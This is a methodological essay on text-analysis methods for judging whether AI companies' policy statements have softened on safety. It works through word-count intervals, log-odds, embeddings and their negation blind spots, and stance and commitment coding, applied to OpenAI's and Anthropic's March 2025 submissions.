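OpenAI's and Anthropic's submissions each use "safety" three times. That is 0.51 uses per 1,000 words for OpenAI's submission, which has roughly 5,900 words, and 0.83 for Anthropic's, which has roughly 3,600. Anthropic's rate is over 60% higher, but the difference means very little with so few uses.

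An interval around a small word count shows how little we can infer from it about a company's general tendency to mention safety. Anyone can verify that the word appears three times, but the same staff with the same views might have written a slightly different text with one mention or five.

The usual shortcut for a 95% interval is the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. For a count of three this gives −0.4 to 6.4, and a negative number of mentions is impossible. The exact Poisson interval works better for small counts. Its lower limit is the average at which three or more mentions would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the average at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. In terms of the chi-squared distribution, which spreadsheets include, the limits for a count of *k* are:

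lower = ½ χ²(0.025; 2*k*)

upper = ½ χ²(0.975; 2*k* + 2)

The first number in each bracket is the cumulative probability and the second is the degrees of freedom. When *k* is zero, the lower limit is zero.

For three mentions, the limits are 0.62 and 8.77. Dividing these limits by each document's length gives 0.10 to 1.49 mentions per 1,000 words for OpenAI and 0.17 to 2.44 for Anthropic. The two intervals mostly overlap.

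A count of zero also has an interval, with an upper limit of 3.69 mentions. In a 5,000-word document, that is 0.74 mentions per 1,000 words, more than OpenAI's measured rate. A company that typically used "safety" as often as OpenAI did would still not use it at all in about 8% of documents of that length, so a zero like Meta's is weaker evidence of a low rate than it seems.

The same caution applies to changes over time. Suppose a company mentions safety six times in one submission and twice in the next submission of the same length. If its tendency to mention safety had not changed, each of the eight mentions would be equally likely to appear in either document, like eight tosses of a coin. A split at least as uneven as six to two would happen 29% of the time, so the drop of two thirds could easily be due to chance.

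Even the exact interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats mentions as independent when they tend to cluster, as OpenAI's two in one bullet point did. With many documents, the analyst can allow for clustering by drawing whole documents at random, with replacement, until the new set has as many as the original, and then calculating the rate for that set. The analyst repeats this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the interval.

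### When "security" replaces "safety"

A company can also lower its count by changing its vocabulary. If it replaces "safety testing of frontier models" with "national security testing of frontier models", it uses the word "safety" one less time but still discusses the same subject. Anthropic's submission, which uses a national-security framing, is an example.

Adding "security" to the dictionary would raise the counts, but most of the new hits have little to do with dangerous models. The word appears about 48 times in Anthropic's submission and about 41 times in OpenAI's, or 13.3 and 6.9 times per 1,000 words, and these hits far outnumber the handful for "safety". OpenAI wrote about security rules for cloud software, custom AI models for national security work and the security of data centers abroad. Anthropic wrote about protecting laboratories from theft, and some of its hits are names,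 such as the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Reading the hits changes the comparison:

| Use of "security" | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | 41 | 48 |
| About testing AI models or the dangers they pose | 5 | 16 |
| Relevant uses per 1,000 words | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 95% interval for that rate | 0.3 to 2.0 | 2.5 to 7.2 |

Anthropic gave much more of its text to the dangers of AI models than OpenAI did, a difference that the equal counts of "safety" do not show. The intervals do not overlap. Another reader might classify a few borderline cases differently, but OpenAI's five already include two about Chinese models, and the gap is too large for a few cases to close.

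The count still doesn't show whether the companies wanted rules. One of OpenAI's five relevant hits is in its request for protection from state regulations "that focus on frontier model security". That hit adds to the subject's salience even though OpenAI was asking for fewer legal requirements.

### Finding the words that changed

So far the analyst has had to guess which words replaced the safety words. Another approach is to compare the frequency of every word in two sets of texts and see which changed most. But "most" is hard to define, as *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) showed with US Senate speeches about abortion.

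"Fightin' Words" first compares two parties' speeches by subtracting each word's share in one party's speeches from its share in the other's. By this measure, the most Democratic word was "to" and the most Republican was "the". Raw differences favor common words because their counts vary more by chance. If a set of texts uses "the" about 3,000 times, chance alone will often move the count by 50 or so (roughly the square root of 3,000). A word that appears about 60 times will typically move by about 8. A chance fluctuation in "the" can therefore exceed a real change in "safety".

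Deleting common words in advance doesn't solve this, because it would remove "her", which matters a great deal in speeches about abortion, and leave "Senate" near the top of the list. Ratios have the opposite problem, because rare words produce extreme ratios from a handful of uses. The odds of a Republican senator using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but for "April" they were 7.4 times.

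Monroe and colleagues instead measure the difference in a word's odds and divide it by its uncertainty. For a word that appears *y*₁ times among the *n*₁ words of the new texts and *y*₂ times among the *n*₂ words of the old ones, the weighted log-odds are:

δ = log[(*y*₁ + α) / (*n*₁ + α₀ − *y*₁ − α)] − log[(*y*₂ + α) / (*n*₂ + α₀ − *y*₂ − α)]

variance of δ ≈ 1/(*y*₁ + α) + 1/(*y*₂ + α)

*z* = δ / √variance

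Without α and α₀, each fraction would be the odds of the word, its count divided by the count of all other words. Taking logarithms gives a doubling and a halving the same size but opposite signs. A negative δ means the word has become less common.

The term α adds imaginary uses of the word to both sets, and α₀ is the total of α over all words. These additions keep the formula defined when a count is zero. They also reduce the measured difference between the two sets, so a word needs more evidence to stand out. A good choice is to make α proportional to the word's frequency in a larger body of similar text. For the March 2025 submissions, a sensible source would be the 10,068 responses published by NITRD, a federal technology research program.

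Dividing the change by the square root of its variance gives *z*, the change measured in standard errors. The variance is large when either count is small, so this division reduces the scores of rare words.

In this constructed example, the old and new texts contain 50,000 words each, α₀ is 1,000, and α is 60 for "the", 1 for "safety" and 0.01 for "biosecurity":

| Word | Old count | New count | Change per 1,000 words | δ | *z* |
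|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3,000 | 2,900 | −2.0 | −0.04 | −1.4 |
| safety | 60 | 30 | −0.6 | −0.68 | −3.1 |
| biosecurity | 3 | 0 | −0.06 | −5.71 | −0.6 |

By raw difference, "the" changed most. By δ alone, "biosecurity" did, on the strength of three uses. Only *z* puts "safety" first. (The variance formula is rough when a count is zero, but the conclusion that three uses are weak evidence is sound.)

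If "safety" had a strongly negative score and "national security" a strongly positive one, the analyst would have good reason to check whether the second term had replaced the first. The program should count two- and three-word phrases as well as single words so that it can score terms like "national security." The analyst would still have to read the statements to confirm a substitution, because in a vocabulary of 5,000 terms, around 250 would pass the usual cutoff of 1.96 by chance even if nothing had changed.

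Analysts should avoid tf.idf here, another common weighting scheme, which gives less weight to words that appear in many documents. Loughran and McDonald used a version of it successfully to keep very frequent words from dominating their scores. But one factor in the weight is the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In a corpus of safety frameworks, where every document contains "safety", that factor is the logarithm of 1, which is zero, so the word would have no weight however often each company used it.

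### Yearly counts from OpenAI's website

Larger corpora have fewer problems with chance, but other errors remain. Wilfley and colleagues published yearly counts of keywords in OpenAI's web articles, including these:

| Keyword | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
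| responsible | 0 | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |

The corpus contains 687 uses of "safe" and its forms in 2024 and 322 in 2025, a fall of 53%, but it ends in July 2025. If the 2025 data cover seven full months, the same pace would give about 552 uses for the year, a fall of 20%. If they cover six and a half months, the full-year figure is about 594, a fall of 13%. Both estimates assume that OpenAI kept using the words at the same rate for the rest of the year, which may be wrong if it publishes its longest safety documents alongside major product releases. Comparing January through July of both years would avoid this assumption, but that requires monthly counts.

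More seriously, the table has no yearly word totals, so readers can't convert its counts into rates. Suppose OpenAI published 400,000 words in 2024 and 150,000 in the part of 2025 that the corpus covers. Its rate would have risen from 1.7 to 2.1 uses per 1,000 words, even as the count fell by more than half. These totals are invented, and the real ones could show either a rise or a fall in the rate. The missing totals also make the steep rise in 2023 hard to interpret. "Safe", "risk", "policy" and "responsible" all increased at least fourfold that year, which suggests that OpenAI was publishing more text. Wilfley and colleagues released their code, so another analyst who collected the same articles could calculate the totals.

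One partial remedy is to divide one keyword's count by another's, because both come from the same articles and months. There were 1.78 uses of "safe" for each use of "risk" in 2024 and 1.62 in 2025, a fall of 9%. A formula like the one for the variance of the log-odds, which adds 1/687, 1/386, 1/322 and 1/199, gives a 95% interval from a fall of 27% to a rise of 13%, so the data are compatible with no change. The ratio would also fall if OpenAI wrote about safety as much as before and about risk more often, which hardly anyone would call softening.

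OpenAI's own labels don't show a collapse either. It tagged 10 news articles "Safety" in 2024 and 11 by the middle of 2025. OpenAI has changed how it uses these tags, so they are poor evidence by themselves, but they are another reason not to report the 53% fall as a finding.

Names and multiple meanings distort the longer series. Uses of "safe" rose from 30 in 2018 to 121 in 2019, then fell to 27 in 2020. In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for training AI systems, and each mention of the name counts as a use of the word. Wilfley and colleagues don't report how many of the 121 uses came from the name, so it is unclear how much of the jump it explains.

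The word "policy" appears 143 times in OpenAI's writing from 2017, more than in any later year, even though OpenAI was writing regularly about government by 2024. This is because "policy" is also a technical term in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and error, where it means the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Wilfley and colleagues found the early uses in phrases such as "policy gradient" and "train policy", and the later ones in phrases such as "usage policy" and "policy proposals". An analyst who used yearly counts of the word to measure interest in public policy would wrongly conclude that OpenAI lost interest after 2017 and regained it in 2023. Counting the two groups of phrases separately would remove most of the error, if the analyst also reads a sample of the uses that fit neither group.

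## Comparing meanings with embeddings

A word count finds only the terms the analyst thought to list. If a company promises to "halt a run when testers turn up hazards", a dictionary containing "safety", "pause" and "evaluation" will miss it. Embeddings can find such a passage because they let an analyst compare whole passages instead of searching for particular words.

### From a sentence to a vector

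The list of numbers that makes up an embedding is called a vector. The simplest kind has one position for each word in the vocabulary and records how often a passage uses that word. Analysts usually compare two vectors *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (√(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …) × √(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + …))

The numerator grows when both passages use the same words, and the denominator corrects for length. With word counts, the cosine is 1 when two passages use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words.

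Take three constructed sentences:

- A: We will pause training if evaluations show danger.
- B: We may pause training if evaluations show danger.
- C: Training must stop when tests find hazards.

A and B have eight words each and share seven, so their cosine is 7 / (√8 × √8) = 0.875. A and C share only "training", and C has seven words, so their cosine is 1 / (√8 × √7), or about 0.13. But C's requirement is much closer to A's, because B no longer commits the company to pausing. An analyst who treated low similarity as a sign of a weakened commitment would flag C and miss B.

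A one-word change is harder to detect in a longer passage because it lowers the cosine similarity less. Changing one word in a passage of *n* different words gives a cosine of (*n* − 1)/*n*, so replacing "will" with "may" in a 200-word passage with no repeated words gives 0.995.

Learned embeddings partly solve this problem. A neural network trained on a large amount of text turns each passage into a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, none of which stands for a single word. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the similarity between "pause" and "stop" brings A and C closer together. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) recounts that early learned embeddings gave each word one fixed vector, so "policy" had the same vector in a machine-learning paper and in a Senate hearing. Later models adjust the vector to the context,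 and the newest ones embed whole passages for many tasks.

### Negation and weaker verbs

"Will" and "may" occur in similar contexts, and so do "safe" and "unsafe". Training that gives synonyms similar embeddings can therefore do the same for opposites.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using MPNet, a widely used embedding model. The cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" was 0.81, higher than the 0.78 between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

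Cao found the same pattern in newer models. One test compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of the nine models shown scored the negation as closer, and the ninth scored the two equally. A larger test used pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The models placed a sentence closer to its negation than to its partner about 23% of the time among the pairs rated most similar, and 52% of the time among pairs rated roughly similar.

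Changes can be even harder to detect in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports two sentences of more than 40 words about grant funding, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one was negated.

These tests may make embeddings look less sensitive to reversals than they are. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) notes that people usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two but restate it by rewriting the whole thing. The paper measured word overlap as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. Its reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and its full restatements about 0.06. (Sentences B and C above have overlaps with A of 0.78 and 0.07.) With this difference in overlap, the reversal moved the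 embedding less than the restatement in all 180 cases. When the paper balanced the overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

So embeddings do carry some information about negation, but word overlap can obscure it. This limits their usefulness for studying softened commitments. Companies often change only a word or two when they revise a safety framework, so the unbalanced comparison is the more realistic one.

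Retraining an embedding model helps it detect negation but may not help it detect hedges such as "may". Truong and colleagues retrained MPNet on 248,000 examples, and the cosine for the "hoax" sentence fell to 0.39. The model's score on a test of ranking documents for queries that differ by a negation rose from 8% to 41%, compared with 25% for guessing. But the retrained model did worse at retrieving and clustering texts, two things an analyst wants from embeddings. Its training also treated a hedged sentence such as "I will probably go to school" as a match for "I will go to school". That is reasonable for many purposes, but it trains the model to ignore the kind of edit that separates A from B.

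### Finding safety passages without the expected words

Embeddings are better suited to finding passages on a subject. The analyst writes a query such as "testing models for dangerous capabilities before release", calculates the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of every passage in the corpus, and reads the passages from the highest score down. Anthropic's sentence about required testing for national security risks should rank high even though it lacks the word "safety". Even irrelevant passages get a score, so the analyst needs people to label a sample of passages to choose a cutoff and estimate how many relevant ones fall below it.

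Carvão and colleagues built their scoring instrument on this principle. They defined 31 kinds of provision, such as testing requirements and export controls, and grouped them under five policy objectives. They then split 91 policy texts, mostly from the United States, into 1,854 overlapping passages of 200 words, because a single vector for a long text would average a short clause on testing with everything around it. For each definition, they kept the score of the text's best-matching passage, then took a weighted average of these scores for each objective. Because only the best match counts, one stray passage can raise a score, and longer texts have more chances to produce one.

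Most scores fell between 40 and 65 on a scale where 100 is a cosine of 1. The published scores separate most subjects fairly well. Of the 71 texts that the researchers assigned to civil rights, antitrust, industrial policy or national security, 60 scored highest on their assigned objective. Of the 20 assigned to safety, only 9 did, while 8 scored highest on national security and 3 on civil rights. (The paper reports 73 matches across all 91 texts, but its table shows 69.) On average, the safety texts scored slightly higher on national security (54.7) than on safety (53.3).

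Carvão and colleagues regard this overlap as a real feature of AI policy, since protecting a system from attack serves both goals. That is partly true, but some of the overlap comes from their definitions, which include cybersecurity under both objectives. Seven of the eight texts that leaned toward national security are sections of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which the March 2025 submissions were meant to influence. These sections' scores are consistent with the plan treating safety as a national-security matter, but because the definitions overlap so much, the scores alone can't show that the framing changed.

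The scores also don't show whether a text supports a rule. The researchers warn that the scores measure the presence of a topic and don't distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts or exempts it. Executive Order 14365, which directs the federal government to challenge state AI laws, scores 49.3 on safety. New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, scores 53.3. California's SB 53 appears twice in the data, scoring 55.3 and 43.9, perhaps because the two rows cover different parts of the law. That gap is nearly three times the gap between the executive order and the RAISE Act.

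The researchers also asked six commercial language models to score some of the same texts from 0 to 100. They concluded that these models "flatten" policies by giving the main subject a high score and everything else a very low one. For the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, the embedding scores ran from 39 for industrial policy to 50 for antitrust, while Gemini 3 Pro gave industrial policy 2.5 and antitrust 100.

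I doubt this counts much in favor of embeddings. The language models' prompt defined 0 as "not addressed", whereas Cao found that most embedding models gave even unrelated sentences a cosine between 0.2 and 0.8. SB 53 is about frontier-model safety, yet its embedding scores were 48 for antitrust and 55 for safety. Five of the six language models gave it 0 for antitrust, which seems more accurate. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings can compress the range of scores and that other prompts might have changed the language models' answers.

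### Grouping phrases into themes

Analysts can also group vectors without writing a query first. Wilfley and colleagues extracted two- and three-word phrases from OpenAI's articles and papers and turned each into a vector with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model. They then clustered the vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds regions where many vectors lie close together. It determines the number of clusters from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it. The researchers read the phrases in each cluster and gave it a label, such as "Reinforcement Learning Policy" or "Public Data & Security Controls".

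On Wilfley and colleagues' map of OpenAI's web articles, the clusters for safety engineering, governance, security and transparency overlap. They are more distinct in the research publications. Wilfley and colleagues infer that OpenAI combines many concerns into a single idea of "AI safety" when it addresses the public. The map gives only modest support for this, because it reduces 384-dimensional vectors to two dimensions, and clusters that overlap on the map may be far apart in the full space. The cluster labels also depend on judgment, so a second person could name the clusters independently and the analyst could report how often the two agree.

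The phrases are more informative about "policy". Wilfley and colleagues found that its meaning shifted from machine learning to governance in both OpenAI's research publications and the web articles. The publications use the word more than 200 times in both the early and the late period, so a count would not reveal the change. The phrases containing "safety" changed too, from "concrete safety problem" in the early years through "safety bounty" and "safety incident" to "safety testing" by mid-2025. The researchers read the later phrases as the language of compliance and evaluation. Such language could accompany either firmer or weaker commitments, and the phrases can't show which because the researchers had already removed common words from them.

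This evidence of drift comes from the phrases and their dates, not from measured changes in their vectors. The phrase "safety policy", embedded without its surrounding sentence, has the same vector whether it comes from a 2017 document or a 2025 one. Measuring a change in how a word is used requires a separate vector for each occurrence, built from the words around it.

### Testing whether a word's use has changed

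*Structured Embedding Models for Grouped Data* (2017) trains a separate vector for a word in each group of texts. It groups US senators by party and state to find the words that these groups use most differently. A single year of one company's filings would probably be too little text for this.

Embedding regression, which Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart introduced in 2023, needs much less. It uses a technique from *A La Carte Embedding* (2018) that builds a vector for a rare word from its contexts. For each use of the word, the analyst takes existing embeddings of the neighboring words, averages them, and applies a correction learned from a large corpus that reduces the influence of very common words. The analyst then fits a regression in which the outcome is a vector:

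*v* = β₀ + β₁*x* + error

If *x* is 0 for old texts and 1 for new ones, β₀ is the average vector of the old uses and β₁ is the new average minus the old. The length of β₁ measures how much the word's use has changed. *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) illustrates the method with "football" in British and American articles. For company statements, *x* could represent the year or the author, and further terms could account for genre.

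Suppose each vector has only two numbers. Two old uses of "policy" are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), and two new ones are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6). The averages are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), so β₁ is (−0.5, 0.5) and its length is about 0.71.

Two random samples almost never have the same average, so some movement is inevitable. To test whether chance could explain the movement, the analyst shuffles the dates among the uses and recalculates the length of the movement. There are six ways to divide the four uses above into an "old" pair and a "new" pair. The true division and its mirror image both give 0.71, and the others give less. Chance would therefore produce a movement this large in two of the six divisions, or 33% of the time, even though the old and new uses don't overlap at all.

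This test needs a minimum amount of data. With three uses of a word on each side, the smallest possible p-value is 2 in 20, or 10%. Getting below the usual 5% threshold takes at least four uses on each side, and detecting a subtle change takes many more. OpenAI's and Anthropic's March 2025 submissions use "safety" only three times each, so they could never show a significant difference on this test. Even for a common word such as "security", shuffling whole documents is safer than shuffling single uses, but it requires several documents from each company or year. The analyst also needs embeddings trained on suitable text, since the vector for "frontier model" will be poor if the training text rarely included the term.

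Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart use "meaning" only "in a thin sense", to refer to the distribution of other words near the one under study. If a company once used "safety" near "catastrophic" and now uses it near "innovation", that change doesn't establish whether the company's support for safety rules has changed.

### Checking an apparent shift

Before relying on an embedding model, the analyst can test it on minimal pairs made from the corpus. For each of 20 commitments, the analyst writes one version with a weaker verb and another with an equally small but harmless edit. For sentence A, these could be B and "We will pause training if evaluations show hazards". Both share seven of eight words with A, so word overlap can't decide the result. If the model is sensitive to obligation strength, it should usually place the harmless version closer to the original. Chance alone would produce this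 result in 15 or more of the 20 cases only about 2% of the time. If it occurs in only 10 or 11, the model's similarity scores don't indicate whether a commitment has weakened.

Repeating the analysis with a second embedding model shows whether the result depends on the choice of model. Rankings are a better basis for comparison than raw cosines because the models' scales differ. In Cao's tests, unrelated sentences scored between 0.6 and 1 under one family of models, so a cosine of 0.7 may be little evidence of similar meaning. Agreement between two models is weak evidence for the result if both were trained on similar text, because both may handle negation poorly.

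The analyst should then read the passages behind the shift, along with a random sample of the rest. For embedding regression, the passages behind the shift are those where the word's vector lies farthest in the direction of β₁. If "safety" seems to have moved toward the vocabulary of government since 2023, the analyst may find that much of the shift comes from the name of the AI Safety Institute, which the government created that year.

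## Classifying stance and strength of commitment

An embedding can find a passage about testing AI models, but it does not reliably show whether the company wants the government to require those tests. A person or a program has to classify the passage's stance to determine that.

Stance is different from both topic and sentiment, which is the emotional tone of a text. These three constructed sentences share a topic:

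- A: Untested models are a grave danger, and Congress should require tests before release.
- B: We are delighted to offer voluntary testing as a better path than a legal mandate.
- C: Testing is one of the most exciting fields in AI.

A has a gloomy tone and supports a legal requirement. B and C are cheerful, but B opposes the requirement and C takes no position on it. Real submissions raise the same problem. Anthropic began its March 2025 submission by writing that it "strongly supports" the White House's effort to define priorities for AI policy. The sentence has a warm tone but doesn't indicate Anthropic's stance on testing.

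### Naming the proposition and the actor

Analysts need to state the proposition that a stance label refers to, including who would act. "The government should require pre-deployment tests" is a position on legislation, while "We will test before deployment" is one company's commitment. A company can promise to test its own models while opposing a law that would require it to, or support the law without promising anything in the meantime. If an analyst labels both sentences "pro-testing", the labels will not show the change when a company drops its support for the law and offers a voluntary promise instead.

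Statements about a company's own conduct can outnumber its requests to government. Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, used a language model to find 9,917 public stances by 836 large US companies on nine partisan issues, such as climate change and abortion. They counted both statements and actions as stances, so they had the model sort the stances further. Nearly a quarter gave a position without a business rationale, and 3% cited the company's interests to justify supporting a policy. Nearly all the rest announced the company's own practices. A total of all 9,917 would therefore mostly reflect what companies said about their own practices.

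### A scheme for stance

Four codes are enough for most passages. The examples in this table are constructed, and the proposition is "The government should require pre-deployment tests".

| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The company endorses the proposition | Congress should require tests before release. |
| Conditional support | The company endorses it if something else is true | If models can help people build weapons, Congress should require tests before release. |
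| Oppose | The company rejects it or asks for something incompatible with it | Testing should remain voluntary. |
| No position | Nothing in the passage settles the question | Testing is essential to trustworthy AI. |

Coders need to know which evidence takes priority. *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024) includes a codebook for climate news in which coders look first for explicit policy positions. They consider framing, blame, choice of sources and tone, in that order, only if the earlier evidence doesn't determine the score. For company statements, it is safer to score only explicit positions and label anything further as an inference, because framing needs its own code and tone is a weak guide to stance.

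The same codebook separates balanced texts from those with too little content to judge. Stance coding needs this distinction too, because a company that argues for mandatory tests on one page and against them on another has a mixed position and should be coded differently from one that never mentions them. Coding each passage separately keeps a record of the conflicting statements.

"No position" will often be the most common code. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) estimated from 200 hand-labelled documents that only about 25% of the PDFs on lobby groups' websites contained policy positions. Many of the others were product brochures, user manuals and forms. A classifier limited to "support" and "oppose" would wrongly assign a position to every document that didn't contain one.

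The codebook should also distinguish conditions, which must be met before a company would support a rule, from scope limits, which determine whom or what the rule would cover. "Congress should require tests of the largest models" expresses support with a scope limit. Opposition can also be limited in scope. According to Just Security, Google opposed mandatory disclosures that could reveal trade secrets or details of a model's architecture, but accepted that some minimal disclosures might be warranted, so it would be wrong to code Google as opposed to all disclosure rules.

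### A scheme for obligation strength

Obligation strength applies to what a company promises about its own conduct. A simple scale has three levels and a zero, shown here with constructed examples:

| Code | Typical wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | "must", "will", "commit to" | We will test every model before release. |
| 2 | "should", "aim to", "intend to" | We aim to test every model before release. |
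| 1 | "may", "can", "might" | We may test models before release. |
| 0 | No commitment by the company | Testing will become more important. |

The code depends on more than the verb. "Will" can introduce a forecast, as when Anthropic wrote that powerful AI technology "will be built during this Administration". It can also state a legal fact, as when OpenAI noted that overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress". Neither sentence commits its author to anything. A coder should give a 3 only when the company itself would act and could fail to do what it said.

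Hedges vary in how much freedom they give the company. "We believe" gives it no extra freedom, so it doesn't change the code. "We will generally test" allows exceptions, which lowers a 3 to a 2. "We will test where appropriate" lets the company decide whether to test at all, so it gets a 1 despite the strong verb.

Coders also need to check who controls a condition. "If a model crosses the threshold, we will withhold it" remains a 3, and coders record the condition in its own column. "We will withhold a model if we consider it necessary" gets a 1 because the company controls the condition. Many real promises fall between these two cases, for example when a company's own staff decide whether a model has crossed a published threshold. The codebook should settle such cases with examples before coding starts.

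Passive verbs often leave out the actor. "Models will be tested before release" could mean testing by the company, a contractor or the government. The coder looks for the actor in the surrounding paragraph and records it as unstated if it isn't there. The analyst can then report results with and without the sentences whose actor is unstated. This is especially important when comparing versions of a safety framework, because a change from "we will test" to "models will be tested" keeps the strong verb but omits who is responsible.

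A program can't classify commitments by searching for modal verbs alone. In the phrase "should be required", "should" expresses the company's recommendation and "required" gives the strength of the rule it wants. A program that found only "should" would record a level-2 commitment, even though the company was asking for a legal duty and made no commitment of its own.

### Two requests from March 2025

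In its sentence on testing, Anthropic supports a requirement if there is evidence of critical national security risks. After a dash, it adds that the US government must first gain the capacity to produce and weigh such evidence. The stance is therefore conditional support with two conditions, and a coder who stopped reading at the dash would miss the second.

How far the first condition was from being met is debatable. In the next paragraph, Anthropic reported "concerning improvements" in the ability of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet to support aspects of biological weapons development. A reader could argue that this was already the evidence the condition required, but Anthropic did not say so. The coder should record the condition as written and leave the question of whether it was met to the analysis.

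The same document gets different codes for other propositions. Anthropic supported federal testing capacity without conditions, and asked the administration to develop national security evaluations, secure the necessary computing infrastructure and build an expert team. It also asked the administration to "encourage" companies to share more about how they develop and test models, which is not support for a disclosure mandate. After the White House published its plan, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called "AI development transparency standards" a crucial next step. That phrase doesn't establish support for a mandate either, because standards can be voluntary.

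OpenAI's main regulatory request was federal preemption, where federal law overrides state law. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership through which the government would learn about AI risks and capabilities, evaluate foreign models and coordinate technical standards. Participating companies would receive liability protections, including preemption of state rules "that focus on frontier model security". OpenAI's example was SB 1047, a California bill the governor had vetoed in 2024.

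The coding of the two requests looks like this:

| | Anthropic on testing | OpenAI on preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | No "safety" in the sentence; the section on testing is about 510 words, or 14% of the submission | "Safety" only in the name of an institute; the bullet points on risks, evaluation and standards are about 120 words, or 2% of the submission |
| Framing | National security | National security and economic competitiveness |
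| Stance on "Developers should be required to test their models" | Conditional support | No explicit position; opposition inferred |
| Stance on "Federal law should override state rules on frontier-model security" | No position | Support |
| Condition | Evidence of critical risks, and a government able to assess it | None |
| Scope | Tests for critical national security risks | Companies that join the partnership |
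| Commitment | None | None |

Both companies wrote about national security, so framing does little to distinguish them, but their requests were very different. Anthropic wanted the government to prepare for a possible new duty on developers, while OpenAI wanted to exempt companies that cooperated voluntarily from existing and future state duties. As the final row shows, neither passage commits its author to testing anything, and OpenAI didn't promise to join the partnership it proposed.

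Journalists also read OpenAI's request as an exchange. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) reported that companies could gain the protections by voluntarily working with the AI Safety Institute to review models. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* described what companies would give in return as voluntary data sharing. These accounts support coding participation as a limit on scope.

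OpenAI was less precise in the paragraph introducing the request, where it described relief from 781 proposed state bills related to AI without limiting this to frontier models. A coder should follow the more specific request and note the discrepancy. Just Security correctly listed both OpenAI and Google as supporters of preemption, but the request it quoted from Google did not make protection depend on a company's participation.

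A classifier also needs to identify whom "voluntary" applies to. The partnership would be voluntary for companies, but preemption would bind the states. A classifier that treated "voluntary" as a sign of weak rules throughout the passage would miss the one binding law that OpenAI requested.

### Scoring seven technology leaders

Some researchers score the general attitude of a text instead of coding its stance on particular propositions. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) scores seven technology leaders in this way for excessive trust in technology's ability to solve social problems. The score rose for five of them, which could look like evidence that the industry had become less cautious.

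Pérez-Urbina hand-coded individual sentences for beliefs, such as technology being the main driver of progress, and for responses to concerns about AI, such as acknowledging or dismissing them. Each code has a weight of 1 or 2. The score is the weighted count of codes that favor the doctrine minus the weighted count of those that oppose it, per 1,000 words.

In the study's worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress, each weighted 2, and four that overemphasize efficiency, each weighted 1. These sentences score (6/2 × 2) + (4/2 × 1) = 8 points. Responses to concerns add 2 and opposing statements subtract 5, so the final score is 5.

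The corpus has only 14 texts, two from each leader, chosen from an initial pool of 32. If each leader's score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of the seven scores would rise about 23% of the time. Pérez-Urbina published the codes and weights, which makes the method easier to inspect, but reported no second coder or measure of agreement. The weights also rest on one researcher's judgment. Pérez-Urbina presents the scores as a way to find passages for close reading and warns against treating them as objective measures of a person's beliefs.

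Differences in audience are a bigger problem for the trend. Pérez-Urbina prioritized different types of text when choosing two for each leader, which added variety but made comparisons over time harder. For Google's Sundar Pichai, the study compares a 2020 newspaper article on why AI needs regulation with a 2025 company blog post about a "golden age of innovation". For Dario Amodei, it compares remarks at an AI safety summit about Anthropic's safety framework with an essay on AI's potential benefits. Sam Altman's score rose sharply between two texts published only two months apart.

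Pérez-Urbina cautions that such differences don't necessarily indicate a trend or a change in convictions, because authors adapt to the purpose, audience and venue of each text. Two texts per leader are too few to distinguish a change of mind from a change of audience, so the rise for five of the seven leaders is weak evidence of softening.

The score also combines things that an analyst of softened language needs to separate. Acknowledging a risk subtracts 1, but proposing a technological solution adds 2. If a leader wrote one sentence about misuse and another about building filters to prevent it, the two together would raise the score, even though both are about safety. A proposal for a law would probably count as a non-technological solution and subtract 2. A higher score could result from more writing about technical safeguards, less support for regulation, or more optimism.

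Pérez-Urbina also infers a stance from silence. In 2023, 18 of the 19 leaders in the study's wider group did not sign an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Pérez-Urbina interprets this as divergence from the safety-focused view that was then dominant, but under the scheme above it would be classified as "no position".

### Three kinds of classifier

Once the codebook works for human readers, a program can apply it to more documents. The oldest of the three common approaches is to train an existing language model further on sentences that people have labelled. This requires many examples of every code, including rare ones such as conditional support. If most training sentences about testing are supportive, the model may learn to label any sentence about testing as "support".

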